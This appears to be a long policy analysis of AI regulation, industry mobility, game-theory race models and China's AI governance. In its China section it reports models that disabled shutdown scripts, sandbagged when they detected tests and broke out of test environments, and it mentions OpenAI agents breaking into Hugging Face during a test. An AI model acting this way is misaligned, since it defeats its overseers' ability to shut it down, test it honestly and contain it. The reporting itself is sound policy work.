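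In *Unmasking the Pollution Haven Effect* (2008), Arik Levinson and Scott Taylor studied trade with Canada and Mexico in 130 American manufacturing industries from 1977 to 1986. Net imports rose most in the industries whose pollution-control costs had risen most. For the 20 hardest-hit industries, the increase in net imports that Levinson and Taylor attributed to regulation equaled more than half of the total growth in trade over the period.

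So rules can move production, and companies that threaten to leave aren't always bluffing. But these are the industries where the costs were high. In *Footloose and Pollution-Free* (2005), Josh Ederington, Levinson and Jenny Minier found that pollution control was a small part of total costs for most industries and had no visible relation to their trade. The industries with the highest costs also tended to be the hardest to move.

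Environmental rules of this kind apply to the factory, so a company can make steel in Mexico under Mexican rules and sell it in Ohio. The studies are therefore most useful for judging AI rules tied to the place of training, and of little use for judging market-access rules. Frontier developers resemble the typical industry in that current rules cost them very little. But they are more mobile than steelmakers, because a model in Abu Dhabi can answer a question from Ohio in a second or two, with no freight costs. I expect a costly rule on training alone would move more activity than the 9% that Hanna found.

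American stem-cell research is closer to AI in its dependence on a small number of specialists. In August 2001 President Bush limited federal funding for embryonic stem-cell research to cell lines that already existed. *Growing Stem Cells* (2012), by Jeffrey Furman, Fiona Murray and Scott Stern, counted how often American and foreign scientists built on the field's founding papers before and after the decision, and compared the change with the trend in research the policy did not affect. American output fell 35% to 40% below the level expected without the policy.

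Most of the shortfall came between 2001 and 2003. American research then recovered, led by scientists at elite universities and those who worked with foreign partners. The policy restricted only federal money, so scientists could turn to other sources, and in 2004 California's voters approved $3 billion for the field. A limit on federal funding would hardly affect OpenAI or Anthropic, which are privately funded. The recovery offers limited reassurance about AI, because a two-year dip would outlast a six-month lead. The field also lost ground without a large exodus, because work in the United States grew more slowly than it otherwise would have. A shift in new AI investment would look similar.

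Genetically modified crops are the best example of research leaving a place with strict rules. The EU approved no new ones for planting or sale between 1998 and 2004. A 2003 study for the European Commission by Karine Lheureux and colleagues found that applications for field trials had fallen by about three-quarters since 1998, and that roughly three in five of the private companies that answered its survey had canceled projects. In 2012 the German chemical company BASF said it would move the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to North Carolina and stop developing crops meant only for European farmers.

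The European rules applied to genetically modified crops wherever a company had developed them, so BASF could not escape them by moving. It left because there was almost nobody in Europe to sell to. A market-access rule can therefore drive research away if it effectively closes the market. Regulation was only one cause, since many European shoppers didn't want the crops and activists destroyed field trials. Crop scientists also need to test plants in the soil and climate where farmers will grow them, while an AI developer can train a model for Americans almost anywhere.

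BASF could still sell to farmers in North and South America. A frontier developer shut out of the United States would have no comparable market, so it would be less likely to leave. But the six years without an approval show a risk of licensing. If an American agency had no deadlines and rarely granted licenses, developers and their investors would eventually plan around it, much as BASF did.

### Customers who switch

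Customers can switch to a foreign model in an afternoon, even if the developer they leave never moves abroad. Raffi Krikorian, the technology chief at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, began using Moonshot's Kimi K3 for many daily tasks within days of its launch. "It just seems snappier," he said, according to AsiaOne's *Cheaper, open and intelligent* (2026).

In November the Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese AI models. They obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The chairs concluded that American companies choose Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, easy to customize and nearly as good as the best models (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). They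 also found that American developers offer no open-weight alternative that competes on both price and performance.

American companies use Chinese models for ordinary work. Airbnb runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. One helps with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarizes roughly 250,000 support cases and calls, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models, spending at least $5,000 on each. Anysphere built its main coding model, Composer 2, on a Moonshot model, and the public learned this only after an independent developer identified the Moonshot model.

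Safety rules are a poor explanation for any of this, because the switching happened while federal testing was voluntary and the state laws cost developers very little. Even by the high guess used earlier, passing on Anthropic's whole cost of compliance would add less than two cents to a $10 bill. Competition from China has pushed American prices down by far more than repealing every AI safety law in the country would. Liu (2026) reports in *China's AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices* that OpenAI was cutting the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% and of another model by 20%, and that Anthropic had dropped a planned price rise.

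American rules did not cause the shortage of good American open-weight models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their best models closed mainly because they can charge for access, and no American law forbids them to publish the weights. Critics of SB 1047 warned that it would discourage open releases, since a developer might be held responsible for what others did with a modified copy. American companies fell behind in open-weight models even though the bill never became law.

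Stricter rules could still add to the problem. A two-month wait before each American release would make the newest Chinese model look better by comparison. Warner's point about sudden suspensions also applies, since nobody can take away a model that a customer has already downloaded. Strict liability for open-weight models could also deter American companies that might otherwise fill the gap in the market. These effects depend more on how long a rule delays a product and how predictable the rule is than on whether a rule exists.

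Switching to Chinese models moves less AI development abroad than it might seem. Airbnb and DoorDash told investigators that they had paid Chinese developers nothing. American developers lose the sale and some of the money for research, but the Chinese developer doesn't receive that money. Free access may not last, however. The House chairs warn that newer licenses require some large commercial users to negotiate terms, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models.

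DoorDash said it could replace most of its Chinese models almost immediately, though replacing one that is built into a larger system would take six months. Customers who can switch models this easily can leave American developers, but they can also return if an American company offers a better price.

Open weights create a problem for market-access rules because there may be no seller to regulate. Airbnb has no contract with Alibaba, so Alibaba could ignore an American testing requirement without losing any revenue from Airbnb. If Congress made only sellers test their models, it would burden the American companies that charge for access and miss the free Chinese models that compete with them. Congress would also have to put duties on the businesses that use the models. The House chairs, who oppose heavy regulation, recommend a version of this. They want to keep Chinese models out of federal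 contract work and the riskiest operations in critical infrastructure, and to give buyers a list of the models inside each product.

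## In theory, when does one side's restraint lead a rival to hold back?

In game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on other people's choices, a country whose rival stops may gain by pressing on or by stopping too, depending on how it values each outcome. Supporters of the competitive argument often treat it as obvious that China would keep going if the United States slowed down, but the theory makes this less certain.

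In a simple model, two countries each choose whether to hold back on AI or press on, without knowing the other's choice. The table shows one country's payoffs in three versions of this game, and its rival has the same preferences. The numbers are illustrative, and higher is better.

| Game | Both hold back | Both press on | Press on alone | Hold back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
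| Stag hunt | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Accident game | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each country does better by pressing on, whatever its rival does. Pressing on gives it 4 points instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival presses on. Both countries therefore press on and get 1 point each, although they would each get 3 if both held back. A country that plays this game only once never matches its rival's restraint, even if it can see that the rival is holding back.

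The stag hunt takes its name from a story by Rousseau, in which hunters can catch a stag together but each is tempted to chase a hare alone. Suppose a country gets 4 if both sides hold back, 3 if it presses on while its rival holds back, 2 if both press on, and 0 if it holds back alone. If it thinks its rival will hold back with probability p, holding back is worth 4p on average, and pressing on is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2. Holding back is better only if p is above two thirds. But if the United States held back first and China could see it, China would follow, because it would get 4 by following and 3 by pressing on.

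In the accident game, the main danger of pressing on is an accident at home. Holding back gives a payoff of 4 instead of 3, or 2 instead of 1, depending on what the rival does, so a sensible country holds back either way. China would therefore hold back, but not because of American restraint.

### What changes the game

A smaller prize can turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. If the winner's advantage lasted only a few months, or the loser shared in the benefits through trade, pressing on alone might be worth 2.5 instead of 4. Each country would then prefer to hold back if its rival did, but would still press on otherwise.

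The outcome also depends on who suffers an accident. Suppose that pressing on in the prisoner's dilemma now risks an accident, with an expected loss of 2 points. If the accident harms only the country that causes it, pressing on alone is worth 2 and pressing on together is worth −1. Holding back is then better whatever the rival does, as in the accident game.

Now suppose the accident harms both countries, and the risk comes only from the most advanced model in the world, so a second country that presses on adds nothing to it. A country that holds back alone then gets −2, because it loses the race and still suffers from its rival's accidents. Each country does best by matching its rival, so this is a stag hunt, and holding back is the better choice only if p is above one half. The risk of a worldwide catastrophe is therefore a weaker reason to hold back alone than the risk of a domestic accident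 of the same size, though it is a good reason to seek an agreement.

Repetition can produce restraint even in a prisoner's dilemma. If two countries face the same choice every month, each can promise to hold back as long as the other does, and to press on permanently if the other stops. Suppose a country that cheats gains one point each month until the other responds, then loses two points every month after that. If the other country can respond the following month, the threat deters cheating as long as there is always at least a one-in-three chance that the game continues for another month. If it takes six months to notice and respond, that chance has to be at least 83%. Retaliation won't deter a country that expects to win the race for good within those six months.

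### How the size of the lead matters

These games treat the countries as equals, but the United States is ahead. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of an AI race with a leader. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. Enmity ranges from 0, if a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, if it thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

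When the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If it were more careful, its rival would find it worthwhile to take more risk in order to win. With an enmity of 0.5, a leader that is 0.1 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.2, which leaves an 80% chance of disaster, while a leader that is 0.5 ahead can be completely safe. This supports part of the lead premise, since anything that shrinks the lead could also make the leader less careful.

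Even in this model of a race with one winner, unilateral restraint can make the rival more careful. If a law forces only the leader to be completely safe, a rival trailing by 0.1 can win with a safety level just under 0.9. It has no reason to take more risk than that, so the chance of disaster falls from 80% to about 10%. The leader loses the race, and whether it is still better off depends on its enmity, or how much it would hate to lose. With an enmity of 0.5, its payoff rises from 0.2 to about 0.45, but with an enmity of 1, the payoff falls from 0.1 to zero.

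Armstrong and his colleagues assume that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let luck affect the outcome. They call a race decisive if a small advantage in performance greatly improves the chance of winning. At a decisiveness of 6, a team that is 0.1 ahead in performance wins 65% of the time, and at 50 it wins 99% of the time. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a team that cuts corners is more likely to win as a result.

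In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, the effect of a lead also depends on what each side knows. If capabilities are public, a large lead makes the race safer because the laggard sees little point in taking risks, while a small lead tempts both sides to cut corners. Secrecy can reverse this. In 1957 the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, so the United States rushed to build its own. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose this example to illustrate their model, and it doesn't test whether the model is right.

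But a larger lead can sometimes be more dangerous than a small one. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, models countries choosing between using a risky technology now and waiting until they understand it better. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, the laggard waits until it has caught up. If they are very hostile and the laggard is fairly capable, it takes the risk of using the version it already has, and the danger falls if it catches up. A very large lead is safer because the laggard has too little chance of winning to justify the risk. An American lead of a few months could be dangerous because it could make China desperate enough to take that risk while leaving it a reasonable chance of winning.

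*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race in which those who ignore safety move faster but risk a setback that wipes out their gains, and everyone tends to copy whoever is doing best. When the prize is large and near, a rule improves on the racers' own choices only if the risk of a setback is between 1 − 1/s and 1 − 1/(3s), where s is the speed of a careless racer compared with a careful one. If careless racers are 1.5 times as fast, that range is 33% to 78%. Racers are careful without a rule when the risk is higher, and when it is lower, a rule does harm because speed is worth the risk even for the group as a whole.

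The case for regulation in the middle range assumes that the rule covers every racer, which Congress cannot ensure. The model also assumes that everyone starts level, but its figure for how much faster a racer can go by ignoring safety suggests how big a lead a careful racer would need. A follower with 24 months of careful work left could finish in 16 by ignoring safety, so a careful leader would still win if its lead were longer than eight months. If the follower had 12 months of careful work left, a lead of just over four months would be enough.

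These models mostly describe two racers, but there are more in reality. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 count of 72 research programs on human-level AI in 37 countries, and warns that the least cautious developer may decide the outcome. Very few of those programs could afford to compete at the frontier today, but if several could, China's agreement to hold back would matter less.

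### Seeing whether the other side has stopped

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. These are the preferences of players in a stag hunt. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) uses the exchange to introduce a model of why stopping is difficult.

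In one model, two companies keep improving their technology until they stop for good. The risk of a disaster that would end both businesses depends only on how advanced the leader's technology is. Once this risk is high enough compared with the profit from further progress, each company wants to stop if the other does. If each sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond a certain point, because a company that stops there knows that its rival will notice and then prefer to stop too.

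One company's restraint may not lead its rival to hold back if the rival is slow to notice it. Until the rival notices, the company that stopped first falls behind and still faces the risk of disaster. If the average delay is long enough, neither company gains by stopping first, and both may continue until disaster happens.

Trust also matters, because a company may suspect that its rival would not stop under any circumstances. If trust is low, both companies always race to disaster. If trust is moderate, they may stop immediately or never. If trust is high, two sensible companies are very unlikely to race forever. Faster detection can backfire when trust is moderate, since each company may prefer to wait for the other to stop first. Fudenberg and Koh's model is about companies, but they suggest that it may also apply to the United States and China.

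In this model, a company that stops cannot restart. A president could end an American pause with a signature, so China would have less reason to respond to it than a company in the model has to respond to a rival's stopping. A pause that Congress wrote into law would be harder to reverse and so more convincing.

The later paper *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models developers that can slow down and speed up again. Safety research advances at a steady pace, and the danger begins when AI gets ahead of it. If the danger is low, the developers always race. If it is high, a mutual slowdown is stable and racing forever is not. At levels in between, either racing or a mutual slowdown can last, and which one happens depends on what each developer expects the other to do.

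In one of their middle-range examples, it makes sense for a leader with a small lead to slow to the pace of safety research and let its rival draw level, if both will then continue at that pace. If the rival would keep racing after catching up, slowing down would reduce the leader's expected profit by about 1.5%, so the leader races from the start.

The leader in this example gives up its lead to get a mutual slowdown. It is more willing to do so when the lead is small, because it then gives up less by waiting for its rival to catch up. This casts doubt on the hope that China would match an American slowdown while staying several months behind, since China might reasonably want to catch up first.

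Cooperation is harder when developers can hide their models. Developers often use a model internally before releasing it, and the longer this goes unnoticed, the further ahead a side that cheats can get before anyone responds. In the middle range of danger, a mutual slowdown breaks down once this delay passes a certain length. A country that wants its rival to slow down therefore has a reason to make its own developers reveal what they are building.

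But in Armstrong and Emery-Xu's models, a rival can also become more reckless when it learns that it is close behind. Ideally, inspectors would therefore confirm that a country is keeping to a limit without revealing how advanced its AI is.

How hard it is to verify a rival's restraint depends on the limit. Anyone can check whether a company has published a safety report. Satellites can show whether construction of a data center has stopped, but not what the chips inside are doing. Verifying a limit on training would probably require inspectors, monitoring equipment or records that an outsider could check, and both governments would have to accept foreign access to some of their most valuable computers.

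A leader can also offer something in return for restraint. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a bargain in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries with it. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear power and checks that they aren't diverting material to weapons. When the prize is large, the bargain works only if the gap between the rivals is neither too large nor too small. The obvious things for the United States to offer would be chips or access to American models, but these would also help China catch up.

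People seem to respond to a rival's restraint when they can see it. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved them 1.5 steps and gave a larger immediate reward, but raised the chance of a setback at the end. Among the 338 people in the main analysis, the odds of an unsafe choice were nearly twice as high if the opponent had just made one. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks.

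The result is only suggestive. The researchers set out to test whether a higher maximum risk or a player's attitude to risk would change behavior, and found no clear effect of either. They noticed the response to opponents in a later, exploratory analysis. Unlike a participant in an experiment, a government also has advisers and domestic rivals, and it has far more to lose.

### Which game are the United States and China playing?

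People who say that China would never follow usually have the prisoner's dilemma in mind. The philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe and reject this view in *Against racing to AGI* (2025). They argue that its supporters may overestimate the benefits of winning, and that racing makes a rival more likely to race.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, goes further and questions whether there was a race at all. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), he argues that there was little evidence of a Chinese national effort to reach superintelligence first, and that American talk of a race could help create one. He and Stephen Cave had warned in 2018 that such talk could encourage haste and make cooperation harder even if nobody was racing yet. This is a danger in a stag hunt because if Chinese leaders hear that "whoever wins AI wins", they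 have less reason to believe that the United States would hold back, and p may fall below two thirds.

However, a government can join a race without announcing it, and some Chinese companies have announced that they are joining. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) mentions that Alibaba's chief executive presented a roadmap to superintelligence along with more than $53 billion in investment. That is a company's plan rather than a national policy, and Bauschard's objection that a country can lead in one field and trail in another also applies here.

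The case for a decisive prize doesn't depend on China's present intentions. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), which criticizes the race, traces part of the argument to the political scientist A.F.K. Organski. He thought that a large imbalance of power prevents war, because the stronger side doesn't need to fight and the weaker side would be foolish to. If AI sped up its own development, the leader's advantage could grow into a permanent imbalance of this kind. Once China's leaders understood this, they would have a powerful reason to start racing. The United States might find out too late to respond, so neither repetition nor trust would help much. The argument is strong if the prize is that large.

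But a race for such a valuable prize could still end in a catastrophe that harms everyone. Roussel and colleagues assume that racing to superintelligence carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, based on surveys of AI researchers. With that risk added to the prisoner's dilemma, where winning alone is worth 4 and mutual restraint is worth 3, a country would rather match its rival's restraint if the catastrophe were worse than about −2.7. If winning were worth 10, the catastrophe would have to be worse than about −37. Human extinction might easily be that bad, but a large cyberattack would not be. Two people who agree about China's intentions can disagree about which game the countries are playing because they have different catastrophes in mind.

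Roussel and colleagues' model includes all three games, treating the prisoner's dilemma as part of a broader case in which both countries race. In a fourth situation, a country with a comfortable lead pauses because it fears a catastrophe, while the laggard keeps racing because it sees a chance to overtake. The race is most dangerous when the countries are nearly level. Roussel and colleagues think growing concern about AI is making a mutual pause more likely, though their evidence comes mostly from Western experts and polls. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on developing superintelligence until it is safe.

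The two countries may also see the game differently. If American leaders think they are in a prisoner's dilemma, they will press on. Chinese leaders who see a stag hunt will then press on too, since holding back alone is their worst outcome, and the Americans will take this as proof that China would never have followed. The current race is therefore weak evidence of how China would respond to American restraint. If China limits its own developers while getting nothing from Washington in return, that is better evidence, because it suggests that Chinese leaders think some of the danger falls on China.

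## Does China restrain its own AI developers?

Whether China restrains its AI developers depends on the danger in question. Since August 2023, a company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public has had to register it with the government, which no American law requires. Chinese developers are therefore less free than the competitive argument tends to suggest. But they can train a model of any size without asking permission, and the tests they must pass before release are mostly about politics.

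### What companies must do before release

China mostly regulates AI one use at a time. The main regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which also oversees internet censorship. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) explains that each new set of rules supplements the older ones, so a provider may have to follow several at once.

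| Rule | In force | Before release | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | March 2022 | Services that could sway public opinion assess their security; they file details of their algorithms within ten working days after launch | Warnings, suspensions, fines up to 100,000 yuan (about $15,000) |
| Synthetic media | January 2023 | Providers set up identity checks and label realistic fakes; they assess new tools that could sway public opinion | App stores check assessments and filings; regulators can stop new sign-ups |
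| Generative AI | August 2023 | Providers of public services that could sway opinion assess and register them | The CAC can withhold registration or order a suspension |
| Labels on AI-generated content | September 2025 | Providers build in visible labels and hidden ones in the file's metadata | Platforms look for labels in uploads; app stores check apps before listing them |
| Amended Cybersecurity Law | January 2026 | No new duty for AI developers | Higher fines for existing security duties |
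| Human-like AI services | July 2026 | Providers assess safety and report to the provincial regulator | App stores can refuse apps that lack an assessment; fines up to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) |

The 2023 rule on generative AI matters most to frontier developers. In practice the CAC treats almost any public chatbot as able to sway opinion, so the provider has to test its own model, send the results to the provincial office and wait for registration. A technical standard from February 2024 sets out the tests. The company writes at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, and at least 90% of a sample of the answers have to be acceptable. It also writes at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model has to refuse 95% of those the testers pick. The model may refuse no more than 5% of a third set, which it should answer, so a company can't pass by making its chatbot refuse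 every question about China. The CAC had registered 302 services by the end of 2024.

Registration can delay a product's release. Baidu unveiled its Ernie Bot in March 2023, but the general public did not get it until August 31, when the first approvals were granted. Baidu kept working during those five and a half months and announced a better version of the underlying model in June.

The newest rules cover AI companions, which imitate a human personality to provide continuing emotional interaction. A provider must assess safety before launch, and again when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. It may not offer virtual partners to minors, and it must alert a guardian or emergency contact if a user seems about to commit suicide. The government softened several requirements between the draft and the final version, according to *China bans AI partners for minors and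 lays out AI agent threats*, from the newsletter of Concordia AI, an AI safety organization in Beijing.

The fines are small. The highest in the table is about 3% of New York's maximum for a first violation. The CAC's main power is to keep a product off the market or have it taken down. It reported acting against more than 3,500 AI products in the first stage of a 2025 campaign.

Two other changes in 2026 could have reached further. The amended Cybersecurity Law includes a clause on AI that promises support for research and better monitoring of risks, but Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* treats it as a policy signal that adds no binding duties for developers. The ethics rules issued in March may matter more. Under them, organizations whose AI work may pose ethical risks must set up ethics committees, and some high-risk work needs an expert review. These duties apply to activities rather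 than to public services, so they might cover research that never becomes a product. The high-risk category that Latham & Watkins describes concerns effects on people's behavior, emotions or health.

### Have the rules cost China the race?

A country can evidently require approval for every public chatbot and stay near the frontier. China's registration requirement is close to licensing, the kind of rule supposed to do the most damage to a country's competitiveness. But Chinese developers had no chatbot open to the general public when the rules were written, and three years later their best models were perhaps six months behind the American ones, despite having far fewer chips.

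Chinese rules apply to public AI services and leave training alone, apart from some duties about training data. The 2023 measures exempt anyone who develops generative AI without offering it to the public in China. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* explains that the draft rules on companions also left out in-house use and products for overseas users. No Chinese rule requires a developer to get a license for a very large training run, and DeepSeek didn't need the CAC's approval to train R1.

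This limits what American lawmakers can learn from China. The Chinese record gives some reassurance that tests before release, which the bill by Warner and Schatz would require, need not ruin an industry. It is almost no help in judging a halt to training or a requirement that developers get a license to train. Chinese registration also would not have covered the internal test in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, since those agents were not on offer to the public.

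There are other reasons to be careful with the comparison. China might have been closer to the United States without the rules, and there is no way to check. Chinese officials seem to have worried about the burden on developers. Their first draft of the generative AI rules, in April 2023, would have required providers to guarantee that their training data was true and accurate. The final version, three months later, required only effective measures to improve the data, and added the exemption for research. Political tests may also be easier to pass than safety tests, because a company can put a filter around a finished model. If a model failed a test for hidden deception, its developer might have to repeat much of the training.

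So China's experience counts against the broad claim that any strict rule makes a country lose the AI race. But everything in the table is consistent with the narrower claim that limits on training would make a country lose its lead.

### Rules about content and plans for catastrophe

The 2024 standard lists 31 risks. The first group is violations of "core socialist values", and the others include discrimination, stolen trade secrets and invasions of privacy. Loss of control is not on the list. Sheehan and Singer study Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025), they say that control of politically sensitive content has been the main driver of China's binding AI rules.

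China deals with catastrophic risk mainly through non-binding documents. The most important is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which the standards committee TC260 publishes under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). The first version, in September 2024, said that future AI might acquire resources on its own, copy itself and compete with humans for control.

Version 2.0 followed a year later, with help from companies including Alibaba and Huawei. It pairs nearly thirty risks with countermeasures. It advises developers to leave sensitive material out of the training data so that terrorists can't learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons from a model. To prevent loss of control, it recommends that people keep the final decision at critical stages, and that systems have circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. The advice is thinner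 on open-weight models, where China has most at stake commercially. The framework acknowledges that criminals could use them to train malicious models, but proposes only that developers assess more thoroughly how flaws spread from one model to another, a response Sheehan and Singer call unsatisfying.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (September 2026) is more specific about loss of control. It warns that AI is beginning to improve itself, and that people may be unable to predict or control the speed or direction of its development. It describes models that disabled a shutdown script to keep working, models that deliberately performed worse when they noticed a test, and models that broke out of a test environment and into outside systems to raise their scores. The last case sounds very much like the Hugging Face incident. The framework also calls innovation and development the first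 priority.

A voluntary framework can lead to binding rules faster in China than it usually would in the United States. Within four months of version 1.0's release, TC260 had drafted a list of the standards needed to carry it out, and some of those, on labeling, were in force by the following autumn. Labeling was easy to standardize because companies already knew how to do it, but a standard for keeping models under control would be much harder to write.

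The closest thing so far is a set of joint guidelines on AI agents that the CAC and other agencies issued in May 2026. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), the guidelines require developers to improve at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behavior by agents, and they name "operational loss of control" as a risk. But a requirement to improve doesn't set a fixed standard that a developer could fail to meet. Concordia AI also describes a report that proposes eight technical standards for agents, six of which would be written within one or two years. The report mainly addresses practical problems such as data leaks and unauthorized use of tools, though it also includes limits on autonomy and ways for people to intervene.

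Not all Chinese experts consider loss of control urgent. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a large state-affiliated think tank ranked it a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. The ranking predates the Hugging Face break-in, and Framework 3.0 suggests that official concern has grown since. Still, a Chinese developer faces much more legal risk if its chatbot insults the Communist Party than if its agents try to escape from a test.

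### What Chinese developers do and publish

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed voluntary safety commitments. They promised to attack their own models to find serious weaknesses, set up safety teams and be open about what their models can do. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) quotes Singer's view that these promises showed "a surprising consensus" with American developers, but warns readers not to make too much of it. The commitments include no penalties. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, had also signed an international commitment in Seoul in May 2024 to publish a framework for severe risks, but had not published one by the February 2025 deadline.

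The most detailed Chinese plan for catastrophic risk came from outside the leading companies. In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI published the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*. It sets two thresholds, a yellow line and a red line, for each danger it covers, including cyberattacks, biological weapons, deception and self-replication. A model that crosses the yellow line needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. If it crosses the red line, the developer should suspend deployment, development or both.

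The laboratory then tested a range of recent models against these thresholds and found none over a red line. Most were over the yellow line for persuasion and manipulation, and the researchers could not rule out that models had also crossed it for biological and chemical risks. The framework is roughly what California requires from large developers, but it adds a point at which to stop. Chinese law does not require DeepSeek or Moonshot to adopt it.

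Chinese developers rarely publish safety test results. In the SemiAnalysis count of 857 Chinese releases, nine had safety results at launch. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that including results published later raises the total to only 31, and that 813 releases had no safety disclosure. Registration is part of the reason, because a company meets its legal duty by sending its test results to the CAC, and the public never sees them. Chinese developers therefore test more than they publish, but the compulsory tests mostly cover political content.

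DeepSeek recently did better by commissioning an outside assessment of one of its models, which appeared in November 2026 as Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment*. Concordia AI designed, ran and interpreted the tests. DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings, and the two had agreed in advance on a fee that did not depend on the results. But DeepSeek still chose and paid the assessor, as American developers often do. If "0813" in the model's name refers to an August 13 release, the results also came out about three months late for anyone deciding whether to use the model when it was released.

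Chinese companies have shown other signs of caution. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* newsletter reported in autumn 2026 that Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 in stages, that ByteDance had a new safety department and that Moonshot was curbing the use of Kimi for cyberattacks. Concordia AI also counted 57 Chinese papers on frontier AI safety in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). Much of this work is done at universities, though, and the companies don't have to use it.

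There is stronger evidence that practice is weak. The think tank that ranked loss of control fairly low tested coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Official testing also has gaps. Ding, in *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, discusses a benchmark from a research academy under China's industry ministry that lists "appeal for power" among its topics. The benchmark's update for early 2025 reported only on hallucination, models' tendency to make things up. Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, reports that a newer state-led benchmark also targets data leaks and hallucinations. These are real problems for customers, but a model could do well on both and still help someone build a weapon.

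### Why does Beijing regulate?

Most of the Chinese rules came before any comparable American ones. China was registering chatbots more than two years before California's SB 53 took effect, and the United States still has no federal equivalent. Beijing adopted most of its rules when there was hardly any American restraint to match.

These rules had domestic aims. The 2022 rules on algorithms responded to complaints about addictive feeds and about delivery apps that pushed their drivers too hard, and they gave the state more control over what people see online. The rules on AI companions address concerns about lonely users and children. A chatbot that spreads dissent is a problem for the Communist Party whether China is ahead or behind in AI, so the Party has reason to restrain it whatever Washington does. This is close to the accident game described earlier, in which a country holds back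 because the harm falls at home.

China's generative AI rules are evidence against the claim that it would never accept limits on its AI companies, but they don't prove that it would match an American limit. Beijing regulates for its own reasons, which could also lead it to stop, and it has shown that it worries about falling behind, as American critics of regulation do. The State Council, China's cabinet, planned to submit a general AI law in 2023 and again in 2024, then dropped it from its 2025 plan. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* notes that after the generative AI rules, the regulator worked through yearly frameworks rather than rushing into new binding law. A Chinese official said in August 2026 that research on broader legislation was speeding up.

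The export rules that Beijing proposed on October 16, 2026 show how hard it can be to separate safety from competition. They would control 23 AI technologies, including some in models and agents, but would exempt foreigners who use a model through its developer's servers, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) says the rules would ban the export of technology for generating malicious code and restrict tools that find software flaws. These limits look like safety measures, although anyone could already download the GLM-5.3 model, and the proposal would also keep valuable technology in China.

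The exemption fits either motive, since a company that runs its own model doesn't release its parameters and can cut off abusive users. Scholars in DigiChina's *Forum*, a Stanford discussion, were also unsure whether earlier talk of such controls came from fear of dangerous models or of leaking know-how. The controls may not restrict developers much. Within a week, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them abroad, according to a state media account cited in ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026).

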